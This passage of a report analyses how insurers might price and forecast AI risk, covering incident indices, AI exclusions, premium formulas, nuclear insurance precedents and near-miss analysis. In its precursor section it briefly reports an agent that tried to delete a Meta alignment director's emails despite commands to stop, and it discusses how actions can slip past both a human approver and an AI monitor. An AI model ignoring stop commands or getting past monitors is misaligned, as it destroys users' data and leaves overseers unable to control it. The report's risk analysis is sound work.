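- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and child safety reports
- 173 lawsuits involving generative or frontier AI

The usage index combines monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed, and business spending on access to models. Spending counts double to balance the other four measures, which mostly reflect consumer use.

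By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index 19.26 times. Incidents per unit of use therefore appear to have fallen to 19.6% of their 2023 level, a drop of about 80% in two years.

AIUC tested this by leaving out one series at a time. The ratio for 2025 then ranged from 11.2%, without ChatGPT's users, to 30.9%, without the AI Incident Database. AIUC also left out every possible pair of series, and the ratio still fell in 35 of the 36 cases. It did not fall when both the database and the lawsuits were left out. That left the incident index with only company disclosures, which had hardly any data for 2023, and the index rose to 145.8 times its starting level.

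The published figures don't quite fit the method AIUC describes. If four series average 3.77, their sum is 15.08, so the other three can average at most 5.03 after one is removed, but AIUC reports 5.94. The usage index has the same problem. Some further adjustment must affect the results, perhaps in how AIUC treats series with no value for 2023. The exact ratio is therefore hard to trust, though the downward trend could still be right.

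The tests also can't detect a bias that most of the series share. If the fraction of incidents that reach these records had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level, the ratio would have dropped by about 80% even if safety had not improved. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting is growing in the AI Incident Database because individual failures are becoming less newsworthy. Company figures may be biased the other way, because better monitoring finds more violations and many recorded cases are harms that the company prevented.

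One of AIUC's comparisons matches incidents and use at the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures rose 5.1 times while daily ChatGPT messages rose 5.8 times. Moderation figures per message therefore fell by only about 12%, while the main index fell by an average of 56% a year. OpenAI's figures measure rule-breaking more than financial loss, so they aren't a better guide to insured risk. But they suggest that much of the main index's fall may come from dividing one kind of activity by another.

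### Why the ratio cannot supply a premium

Trout and colleagues call their conclusion "directional but not definitive". They list most of its weaknesses, including that the data mix actual harms with thwarted misuse and don't cover failures inside businesses. They also acknowledge that three yearly points cannot establish a statistically significant trend. Fitting a straight line to three points leaves one degree of freedom, so a 95% confidence interval for the slope extends 12.7 standard errors in each direction.

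Thirty yearly points still wouldn't give a price, because the index has no absolute level. Suppose one insurer thought in 2023 that the pure premium for an AI agent was $100 and another thought it was $10,000. Applying the index would give them $20 and $1,960, and nothing in the index would show which insurer was closer to the true premium.

The index also leaves out the size of losses. If frequency fell to 19.6% of its old level while the average loss rose to 5.1 times its old level, the pure premium would not change. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from invented refund policies to lawsuits over deaths. An insurer that charges a fixed price per customer could lose money even if the average loss stayed the same. If each customer used AI ten times as much, an 80% fall in incidents per unit of use would still leave twice as many incidents per customer.

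## Insurance claims, and tests used where claims are few

Insurers already sell AI cover, so they must set prices now. Claims are normally their best evidence, but no insurer seems to have published claim counts or loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) for its AI policies by early December 2026. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes claims as sparse and the total premium for dedicated AI liability policies as immaterial. A few insurers therefore test the systems they cover and use the results in place of a claims history.

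### AI cover hidden in older policies

Most companies that have AI cover didn't ask for it. Their general liability, professional liability and cyber policies have no wording on AI, so they probably cover some AI losses by default, which insurers call silent cover. Which policy applies depends on what the AI was doing. Insurance Insider gives the examples of professional liability for advice to clients, employment cover for hiring tools and general liability for problems with customers.

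*AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change* (Souter, 2026) describes a survey by the broker Arthur J. Gallagher, which found that several kinds of insurance were already seeing claims related to AI. If an accountant's AI tool makes a costly mistake, the insurer may well record the claim as ordinary negligence. The small number of known AI claims is therefore weak evidence that losses are small.

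Insurers may also be underestimating the risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

### Exclusions since January 2026

The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* (2026) lists three forms: CG 40 47, CG 40 48 and CG 35 08. The forms' definition of generative AI covers any machine-learning system that can create content, so it treats a chatbot that waits for the next question the same as an agent that acts on its own, as Trout and colleagues point out.

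More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. CSIS also cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions once they are approved, and in April a Gallagher broker told Business Insurance that only a few insurers were starting to adopt the standard forms. Insurance Insider found that the London market had not responded in the same way, although Hopkins (2026), in *AI and Policy Wordings*, put an absolute exclusion for AI risks on the agenda of a Lloyd's Market Association forum that month. CSIS thinks exclusions could become normal at the next round of renewals.

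Exclusions also affect the data, because insurers don't pay claims for losses they exclude. If half of an insurer's customers accepted an AI exclusion next year, its AI claims could halve even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

### Who sells AI cover, and how much

The specialist insurers use quite different evidence. The details here come from Insurance Thought Leadership and CSIS:

| Seller | What it offers | Evidence it uses |
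|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Payment if a model falls below an agreed accuracy or produces discriminatory results | Its own evaluation of the model |
| Armilla | Stand-alone AI liability cover | More than 500 evaluations of AI systems |
| AIUC | Insurance for systems it has certified | Thousands of simulated attacks |
| Testudo | AI liability cover | Data on AI lawsuits |
| CFC | Explicit AI cover within seven existing products | Not described |

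Most technology companies can buy ordinary professional liability insurance with an AI clause added. The insurer bases the price on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, much as it would for a company that sells payroll software.

Specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS. AgentInsured, an online market guide, lists limits of $25 million for Armilla and $9.25 million for Testudo. These limits are small next to the largest AI disputes, such as the one over pirated books that Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, which is also far less than that settlement. Low limits protect insurers, but they also make claims data understate the most severe losses, because a $200 million loss under a $25 million policy is recorded as a $25 million claim.

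Lawsuits are easier to count than claims. The cumulative number of US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo figures cited by CSIS. Insurers can use lawsuit counts to see which kinds of dispute are spreading. But a filing doesn't show what the lawsuit will cost, and companies settle many disputes before anyone sues.

Companies that buy AI insurance may also be riskier than average. In the survey by Jia and colleagues, companies that used generative AI heavily, or had already experienced serious incidents, tended to be more interested in insurance. An insurer that charged every buyer the average company's expected loss would probably lose money.

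### A premium without a loss history

Trout and colleagues propose this formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the pure premium. "Probability" here means frequency.

Insurers can estimate **severity** partly from losses that didn't involve AI. If a chatbot reproduces a copyrighted article, the legal costs should be similar to those when an employee does the same. For the worst cases, insurers can use *red teaming*, in which specialists try to make the system fail as badly as possible. If the specialists can't get an agent to make an unauthorised payment, very large losses of that kind are less likely, though another attacker might still succeed.

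Performance evaluations estimate the **probability** of failure. The tester gives the system tasks like those it will do for the customer and counts the failures. Unlike an industry average, the result describes one system as it works now, which is an advantage when old claims go out of date within months.

**Exposure** is how much the customer uses the system. Trout and colleagues suggest getting this figure from the companies that provide the models.

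**System** adjusts the price for the system's design and safeguards. Some defences against malicious instructions separate the agent's commands from the data it reads, which gives firm guarantees, while others try to recognise attacks and can miss a new one. Nuclear insurers vary their premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security. If the insurer measured the system's failure rate with a safeguard switched on, a discount for that safeguard would count it twice and make the price too low.

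**Sector** reflects how much mistakes cost in different industries. An error by an agent at a bank can lead to regulatory action, while the same error in a shop's stock system may only delay a delivery.

**Accumulation** is an extra charge for the risk that one fault causes losses for many customers at once. Trout and colleagues consider it the most uncertain term.

As written, the formula leaves out expenses, which can be far larger than profit. Suppose the pure premium is $12,000, and the insurer takes off 20% for the system, adds 50% for the sector, adds 10% for accumulation and wants a 10% profit margin. The formula gives a premium of $17,600. If expenses take another 30% of premiums, the insurer needs to charge $26,400.

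### From errors to claims

In a hypothetical example, a company's AI customer service agent handles a million conversations a year and makes one harmful error in every 10,000, or 100 errors a year. If one in 500 errors leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $60,000, the insurer should expect 0.2 claims and a loss of $12,000 a year.

Tests can measure the error rate fairly well. In 100,000 test conversations, the insurer would expect about ten harmful errors. If it found ten, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would imply an expected loss of roughly $6,000 to $22,000. More tests would narrow that range, provided they resembled real conversations and the graders recognised the errors.

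No test can show how many errors turn into claims. That depends on whether customers notice the error, whether they lose money, whether they complain and whether the law is on their side. Suppose the insurer's estimate of one claim per 500 errors could be wrong by a factor of ten either way:

| Errors per claim | Claims a year | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.02 | $1,200 |
| 500 | 0.2 | $12,000 |
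| 50 | 2 | $120,000 |

This hundredfold range would remain even if the insurer measured the error rate perfectly. To narrow it, the insurer needs incident data that links errors to claims in the same systems. A list of claims isn't enough, because it leaves out errors that led to no claim. The reports required by EU and US laws won't help much, because they cover serious incidents rather than ordinary errors.

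Ten claims would be enough for a first estimate of the number of errors per claim, accurate to within about a factor of two. At 0.2 claims per customer a year, an insurer with 50 similar customers could expect ten claims in one year. Finding 50 similar customers is difficult, because a wrong answer about a drug dose is much more likely to lead to a claim than a wrong answer about opening hours.

Munich Re's performance cover avoids much of this problem. It pays when measured accuracy falls below an agreed level, so the test directly measures the insured event. But the customer gets narrower protection, because an AI system can stay above that level and still make one very expensive mistake.

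### Are today's tests good enough?

In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected partners because it could find and exploit software flaws. Pocock, who heads cyber security at the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, responded in June with *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, which argues that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose", as quoted by Insurance Thought Leadership.

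Most of its criticism concerns benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions that let people compare models. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) summarises the main points:

- Benchmarks measure what a model can do, but a high-scoring model can still invent facts or make inconsistent decisions.
- Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable.
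- The best models score so close to the maximum that the results barely distinguish them. One scored about 98% on a programming test.
- Benchmarks don't show whether different customers' systems would fail at the same time.
- A deployed system can receive an almost endless variety of inputs, which no fixed test can cover.

The report also objects to restricted models. In *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*, Mixides (2026) quotes Pocock as saying, "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced." Insurers would add a charge for their own uncertainty about such a model.

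Trout and colleagues accept much of this in a plan published a month later, whose contributors include staff at the insurers QBE and Generali. They call benchmarks blunt instruments that are more useful for spotting trends than for pricing a particular system. They would base prices on regularly repeated tests of the customer's own system. For groups of agents that work together, they also recommend corrupting one agent's output to see whether the others contain the damage. Gallagher Re wants much the same, including realistic inputs, hostile tests and continuous monitoring.

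So the two sides mostly agree about benchmarks. Restricted access matters less than Pocock suggests when a customer already has the model, because the insurer can test the customer's finished system. It matters more to an insurer that wants to compare many models or learn what attackers might do with one.

The more serious objection is that nobody seems to have shown publicly that better test results lead to fewer or smaller claims. Insurance Thought Leadership has seen no such demonstration. It also notes that results from Armilla and AIUC aren't independent, since both companies evaluate systems and sell insurance. Such a company might be tempted to pass a system to win a customer, but it also has a reason to be strict if it shares in the losses.

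An insurer could check whether systems with worse test results produce more claims. Suppose it covers 500 systems like the one in the example and receives 100 claims in a year. If the half with worse test results produced 67 of those claims, chance would be an unlikely explanation. That would be good evidence that the tests help to rank customers by risk, even if the insurer didn't know the exact number of claims per error.

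Cost is another obstacle. Risk & Insurance reports that running a broad set of benchmarks on a single model cost just under $5,000. If testing the customer's system cost the same, an insurer that tested it every quarter would spend about $20,000 a year to assess an expected loss of $12,000. Detailed testing therefore makes more sense for large customers, at least until it becomes cheaper. Small customers that use the same product may have to share its test results.

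### Did nuclear insurers guess right?

Supporters of AI insurance often point to nuclear power. Insurers there had hardly any claims and put the rate of serious incidents at one in 400 reactor-years, while a 1975 US government study put it at one in 20,000. Trout's earlier paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), makes the case in detail. It cites *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981) for the insurers' figure. That figure comes from their premiums and refers to damage to the reactor core. Trout's paper also cites a 1992 review of actual events that found the insurers more accurate.

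Another analysis from 1981, Wood's *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, derives a probability from a premium, using a method that Herbert Denenberg, a former Pennsylvania insurance commissioner, had applied in 1973. Insurers charged a different rate for each layer of liability cover. The rate for the layer between $21 million and $40 million was $1,625 a year per million dollars of cover. Expenses took 42%, which left $942.50 for losses. At that price, an insurer breaks even if it has to pay out the full layer once in about 1,060 reactor-years.

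| Layer of cover | Premium per $1 million | Implied chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | $32,500 | 1 in 53 |
| $2–5 million | $16,250 | 1 in 106 |
| $6–10 million | $6,500 | 1 in 265 |
| $11–20 million | $3,250 | 1 in 531 |
| $21–40 million | $1,625 | 1 in 1,060 |
| $41–95 million | $1,000 | 1 in 1,700 |

These premiums don't imply a single accident rate. One in 400 falls between the rates for the $6–10 million and $11–20 million layers, but it isn't directly comparable with them. Liability insurance covers harm outside the plant, and a reactor core can be seriously damaged without causing much harm there.

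The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island allows a fairer comparison. It happened after about 500 reactor-years and led to $25 million in settled claims. The government study implied one accident of that size every 33,000 reactor-years, and the insurers' premiums implied one every 1,060. The insurers therefore underestimated the frequency of such accidents by a factor of about two, and the government by a factor of about 66.

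This is good evidence against the government's estimate, which gave only a 1.5% chance of such an accident within 500 reactor-years, but much weaker evidence that the insurers were right. If the accident rate was constant, a first accident after 500 reactor-years is consistent, at 95% confidence, with rates from about one per 140 reactor-years to one per 20,000.

The cost later rose above $25 million. Litigation lasted until 2003, and insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. A loss that size reaches the top layer, where the premium implied one accident in 1,700 reactor-years, so the insurers' error was more than threefold. This comparison is a little unfair to the insurers, because the $71 million includes legal costs and many years of inflation.

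It is also unclear how likely the insurers thought accidents were. Wood explains that they set rates by judgement, and that the calculation assumes they made no unusual profit and charged nothing extra for taking on risk. The rate for the top layers may have been a minimum price, since the manager of the insurance pools said no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million. If the premiums included such extras, insurers thought accidents were less likely than the table suggests, and their estimates were further from what happened.

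The nuclear insurers could also lose at most $95 million from one accident. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) finds that the tail of nuclear losses is so heavy that, under its model, the expected damage is infinite unless there is a maximum. The insurers were roughly right about moderate losses, but they never had to price that tail because larger losses were left to the government and the public.

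AI insurers can copy the low limits, but nuclear insurers had other advantages. They inspected a small number of sites whose design changed slowly, and they knew they were insuring a nuclear risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that insurers do much worse with risks they haven't thought about. Before the September 2001 attacks, they usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost, and they then faced $32.5 billion of insured losses. Silent AI cover is closer to that example than to nuclear insurance.

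### One fault, many claims

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the foundation models that businesses use through programming interfaces, according to Trout and colleagues. (A foundation model is a general model on which companies build their own products.) One faulty update could therefore affect companies in unrelated industries on the same day. The insurer Chubb warns that an AI system may also repeat one mistake across thousands of decisions within a single company.

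Such events can make a complete claims record misleading. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers like the one in the earlier example, who together produce 200 ordinary claims a year, costing $12 million. Four hundred of the customers use the same model, and each year there is a 2% chance that a fault in it causes five extra claims at each of those customers. That would add 2,000 claims, costing $120 million. The true expected loss is $12 million plus 2% of $120 million, or $14.4 million a year.

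Now suppose the insurer has recorded every claim for ten years:

| Shared failures in ten years | Chance | Average loss a year | Compared with the true expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | $12 million | 17% too low |
| One | 17% | $24 million | 67% too high |

Either way, the record contains at least 2,000 claims, more than the 1,082 that the simplest standard for full credibility requires. An actuary who applied that standard would base the price entirely on the record, and that price would almost certainly be wrong.

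Pooling data with other insurers wouldn't solve this. Ten insurers would have ten times as many ordinary claims, but their data would cover the same ten years and the same shared failures. Waiting longer would help only if the risk stayed the same, but the developer would fix the fault that caused the last failure, and new versions would bring new faults. Customers would also move between models. If 600 of the 1,000 customers came to use the same model, the cost of a shared failure would rise from $120 million to $180 million, and the old claims wouldn't reflect the increase.

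Limits on individual policies don't help in this example either. Each affected customer loses $300,000, far below the $25 million that a specialist policy might cover. The danger to the insurer comes from 400 customers claiming at once.

Trout and colleagues think the danger is low or manageable for now, because most AI systems still do fairly narrow jobs, but expect this to change quickly. They suggest that insurers exclude losses caused by a fault in the underlying model. Such an exclusion is easy to write, but without detailed logs it is often impossible to tell whether a mistake came from the model or from how the customer set it up. It would also remove from coverage a risk that customers can do little about.

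An insurer can price shared failures by recording which model each customer uses, estimating the loss if that model failed, and multiplying that loss by an assumed probability. A question on the application form is enough to identify the model. To help estimate the loss, the insurer could give the same difficult inputs to many customers' systems and see how often they fail together, though this wouldn't reveal a fault that a future update might introduce. The probability would still be a judgement, much as it was for nuclear insurers.

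After talking to insurers, Trout suggested in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that a few might cover a leading AI developer against catastrophes, up to a few hundred million dollars, for about 6–10% of the amount insured. Cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. If those are annual premiums and expenses take the same share as they did for nuclear insurers, the price implies a total loss every 17 to 29 years. Insurers may think a catastrophe is that likely, but much of the price is probably a charge for uncertainty about the risk.

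## Forecasts made from incident counts and near misses

A few researchers have tried to forecast AI incidents, mostly by projecting the counts in databases built from press reports. Hardly anyone has checked how accurate these forecasts are. Nuclear regulators instead use near misses to estimate the risk of rare disasters.

### Projecting the database counts

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Two annual counts can fit very different trends. The count would reach about 1,000 in 2030 if it kept rising by 129 a year, or about 3,300 if it kept growing by 55% a year.

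A team at a forecasting hackathon used more of the database's history. It fitted a Poisson regression in which the expected count grows by a constant percentage each year, except that the rate could change in 2021, when the database began to grow faster. Its median forecast was 438 incidents for 2026 and 1,902 for 2030, with a 90% range of roughly 1,250 to 2,500 for 2030. The team called the 2030 range a 6- to 11-fold increase, which is measured from the 215 incidents in its data for 2024. The increase from its own forecast for 2025 is only 4- to 8-fold.

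The team also ran the model on older data to see how well it would have predicted 2022 to 2024. Stanford's figure allows a rough score for 2025 as well:

| Year | Forecast | Recorded | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 | 7% too low |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 | 19% too low |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 | 5% too low |
| 2025 | 302 | 362 | 17% too low |

The score for 2025 is rough because the two sources count incidents differently. For 2024, Stanford counted 233 and the team counted 215. Comparing growth rates reduces this problem, but the forecast of 40% growth is still below the recorded 55%.

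These errors are respectable for a one-year forecast, but a simple projection of recent averages did better in 2022 and 2023. The regression did better overall because the simple method predicted only 160 incidents for 2024. The 90% range is harder to judge, since the team adjusted its width until all three test years fell inside it. The team also built the model to rule out a falling total, so its prediction of a rise is partly an assumption.

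*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* forecasts self-driving incidents with ARIMA, a standard method that predicts a series from its past values. February 2025 had four incidents after an adjustment for late reports, well above average. The fitted model treated nearly all of that jump as noise and predicted 0.8 incidents for every month up to February 2026, with a 95% range from −0.9 to 2.5. The impossible negative values show that the method is poorly suited to such small counts, as the paper acknowledges. The forecast period is over, but nobody seems to have published an assessment of the forecast's accuracy.

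Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2025) had similar trouble in cybersecurity. In *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings*, they tried a related method on sightings of individual software vulnerabilities, but it was unreliable because the data were sparse and came in bursts. They suggest simple curves in which activity fades after a burst. Such curves could help with a burst that has already begun, but not with predicting the next one.

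### Questions on forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms state in advance how they will resolve each question, which makes forecasts easier to score. In February 2026, Good Judgment Open (2026) asked how many AI incidents and hazards in healthcare the OECD's monitor would show for February to May. The monitor showed 59 for the same months in 2024 and 103 in 2025. On the day the question opened, forecasters gave a 72.5% chance to a total between 105 and 134. Another year of 75% growth would have produced about 180, but forecasters gave a 2% chance to 165 or more.

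No published analysis seems to compare the crowd's forecast with the outcome. Even a good score would be weak evidence about harm to patients, because the monitor's totals include hazards and duplicate entries. To score well, a forecaster would need to understand how the OECD's software sorts news articles.

Other forecasting questions are about harm itself. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and the public in May and June. It asked how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. If such an event does happen, the experts' median estimate is a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives roughly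 a 16% chance by then, so it may take many years to learn whether the experts were well calibrated.

The same survey includes a forecast that can be scored sooner. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expects $25 billion if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. By 2031, the figures are $46 billion and $70 billion. These forecasts measure losses in money, as insurers need, but the FBI's total covers crimes with and without AI, and it too can rise because more victims report them.

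### How reports can double while the rate falls

Suppose that reports of incidents with an AI agent double in a year, while use of the agent grows by 50% and the probability that an incident is reported rises from 10% to 16%. The growth in use and reporting alone would multiply reports by 1.5 × 1.6 = 2.4. Reports only doubled, so the rate of incidents per use must have fallen to 2 / 2.4 of its old level, a drop of about 17%.

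| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 200 | 100% higher |
| Reporting probability | 10% | 16% | 60% higher |
| Incidents | 1,000 | 1,250 | 25% higher |
| Deployment-years | 10,000 | 15,000 | 50% higher |
| Incidents per 100 deployment-years | 10 | 8.3 | 17% lower |

An insurer that charges per deployment could lower its price if the average loss stayed the same. A government planning for total harm should expect an increase, because the number of incidents still rose by a quarter. Both conclusions depend on the reporting probability. If that probability had risen only to 12%, the number of incidents per deployment would have risen by 11%.

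*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* finds that press-reported incidents involving self-driving cars stayed roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

California also requires companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions, and those reports provide a check on the press count. From January 2019 to February 2025, the correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match in movement. Shifting the press count by two months raised the correlation to 0.20, still too low to rule out chance. After Cruise suspended its service in October 2023, its officially reported collisions fell to almost zero, but the press count rose because journalists were covering the company's troubles.

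The paper concludes that experts should use the counts to judge what phase a type of harm is in, such as rare, rapidly expanding or endemic, rather than to calculate an exact risk. As a demonstration, the researchers picked out Waymo's first incident in California, Cruise's arrival there and Cruise's withdrawal from press reports. Because they already knew the industry's history, this is weak evidence that experts could spot such changes as they happen.

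### Correcting for late reports

A forecaster can adjust for reporting delay by checking how earlier years filled in. In this invented record, all incidents that will ever be reported arrive within two years after the year in which they happened:

| Year of incident | Reported in 2023 | Reported in 2024 | Reported in 2025 | Known so far | Estimated final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
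| 2024 | – | 90 | 45 | 135 | 150 |
| 2025 | – | – | 120 | 120 | 200 |

Of the cases eventually reported for 2023, 60% had arrived by the end of that year and 90% by the end of 2024. If later years follow the same pattern, the 135 known cases for 2024 imply a final total of 150 (135 / 0.9), and the 120 known cases for 2025 imply 200 (120 / 0.6). The estimated total therefore rises 33% from 2024 to 2025, although the number of known cases falls 11%. Actuaries use this calculation, called the chain-ladder method, to estimate claims that have not yet reached them.

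The method fails when people start reporting faster or slower. Suppose that a new law took effect in 2025 and 80% of that year's reports arrived by December. The 120 known incidents would imply a total of 150, the same as in 2024. A forecaster who still assumed 60% would estimate 200, a 33% rise that never happened. A company that searches its old files, or an editor who works through a backlog, can also change the reporting pattern. The method can't account for incidents that nobody ever reports, because it only adds reports that will eventually arrive.

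Late additions make a large difference to yearly totals in the AI Incident Database. Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 gives incident dates for 119 of the entries numbered 1471 to 1592. Of these incidents, 72 happened in 2026, 37 in 2025 and ten earlier. If Stanford made its count before May, the total for 2025 has since grown from 362 to at least 399, and the hackathon team's forecast was about 24% too low instead of 17%. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) also warns that the database's totals for past years keep changing. A forecasting question about these totals therefore needs to specify the date of the count.

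To judge how complete a recent count is, a forecaster needs to know the delay between an incident and an editor's creation of the database entry. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* calculates the time from an incident to the press report about it, and for deepfakes since 2021 the median is one day. That short delay doesn't show that last year's count is nearly complete, because several of the entries that editors added in mid-2026 are for deepfakes from Kosovo in late 2025, which the press had already covered. An analyst could measure the delay until entry by comparing the database's weekly snapshots, which go back to 2021.

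### Near misses at nuclear plants

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators made a similar mistake, and part of the core melted.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979 to learn from events like the one at Davis-Besse. The law requires plants to report specified failures. For each serious one, analysts mark the failed equipment in a model of the plant and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, allowing core damage. Suppose a pump breaks down and either of two backups could replace it. If one backup fails 5% of the time and the other 1%, and they fail independently,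 the event's conditional probability of core damage is one in 2,000. The NRC calls an event a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million.

Adding these probabilities up gives an estimate of the accident rate:

accident rate = sum of conditional probabilities / reactor-years

Fifty precursors in 100 reactor-years, with an average one-in-1,000 chance of leading to an accident, would imply one accident every 2,000 reactor-years. Because the estimate is based on precursors, it can be made even if no accident has occurred.

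The programme's first report, published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 1982, identified 169 precursors from the years 1969 to 1979. It estimated one severe accident every 220 to 590 reactor-years, a range that includes the nuclear insurers' figure of one in 400. Most of the estimated frequency came from a few events, chiefly Three Mile Island, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 and a loss of instrument power at Rancho Seco in 1978.

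The industry's safety institute objected that the estimate was far too high, arguing that the models were too generic and underestimated how often operators would fix problems in time. Adding up the probabilities can also count the same danger more than once. Suppose that two safeguards each fail in one of every ten emergencies, independently, and an accident happens only if both fail. In 1,000 emergencies there should be ten accidents, 90 cases in which only the first safeguard fails, and 90 in which only the second does. Each of those 180 near misses has a conditional probability of an accident of 0.1, so the sum is 10 + 9 + 9 = 28, nearly three times the true number of accidents.

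US commercial reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core-damage accident. The rates in the 1982 report imply at least seven over that period. The early estimate may have been too high, but the plants also improved their training, procedures and equipment after 1979, partly because of what they learned from precursors, and the accident record can't separate these two explanations.

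Precursors remain useful because an accident count of zero provides so little information. No accidents in 4,000 reactor-years is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any rate up to about one per 1,300 reactor-years. Precursors also show where the danger is. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's analysts put the probability of core damage at about six in 1,000, one of the highest figures since Three Mile Island.

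### Heinrich's triangle

A much simpler method uses the ratio of near misses to injuries. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the US insurer Travelers, proposed that every major injury at work comes with 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. If this ratio were fixed, a company could forecast its major injuries by dividing its near misses by 300.

Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because the original records have not survived. Later evidence is mostly against a fixed ratio. In 1998, Saloniemi and Oksanen found that deaths in Finnish construction tended to be higher when fewer accidents were reported. BP's refinery in Texas City had a low rate of personal injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. Slips and cuts have different causes from explosions, so preventing them does little to prevent explosions. In 2025, serious runway incursions rose while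 the total fell slightly, which fits the same pattern.

There is better evidence for the weaker claim that sites with more minor incidents are more likely to have serious ones. In a 2018 study of more than 25,000 US mining sites, Yorio and Moore found that sites with more minor injuries were more likely to have a death later. Near misses may therefore help an insurer rank similar customers by risk, even though no single ratio predicts how many disasters will follow.

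Assuming a fixed ratio of minor to serious incidents would be particularly risky for AI. If a company halved its chatbot's harmless factual errors, that ratio would predict half as many serious incidents. But most of the serious risk might come from an agent with permission to make payments, which the chatbot's improvement wouldn't affect.

### What precursor analysis would need for AI

For AI, analysts would have to define the disaster, then work out which safeguards would have to fail for a near miss to become one. The disaster might be, for example, the permanent loss of a customer's database. If agents wrongly deleted live data 100 times in 10,000 deployment-years, and companies failed to restore it from backup one time in 50, each deletion would have a 2% conditional probability of permanent loss. That would imply two permanent losses, or one every 5,000 deployment-years. Companies can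 measure the 2% by testing their backups, so this kind of loss looks like a feasible place to start.

Other safeguards are harder to model. A human approver and an AI monitor might each miss one dangerous action in ten. One in 100 would then get past both if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten would if the same actions fool both. The monitor may well run on the same model as the agent, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Attackers also look for actions that get past every safeguard. Analysts would have to test the safeguards together, and even then the result might hold only for the attacks they tried.

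Analysts would also need a fairly complete record of near misses. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI, and the EU's definition of a serious incident mostly leaves them out. Collections of press reports include some. One entry in Atherton's list describes an agent that reportedly tried to delete the emails of Meta's AI alignment director despite commands to stop. To give that event a conditional probability, an analyst would have to know what else could have stopped the agent and whether the emails were backed up.

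Automatic logs would help, but they would miss some events. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. They also describe an attempt to use language models to infer possible causes from incident reports and arrange them in a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine. That could speed up the modelling, but someone would still have to estimate the probabilities.

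### Do old incidents predict new ones?

Trout and colleagues argue that frontier AI changes too fast for insurers' usual approach of starting with limited cover and expanding it as loss data accumulates. By the time an actuary has enough claims, customers are using different systems for different jobs. If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months, today's agents can complete tasks about 23 times as long as agents from 18 months ago could. The older agents' incident rate might be a poor guide to the risk of today's agents, which people trust with much larger jobs. The same objection applies to precursor analysis, because an update can change how often a safeguard fails.

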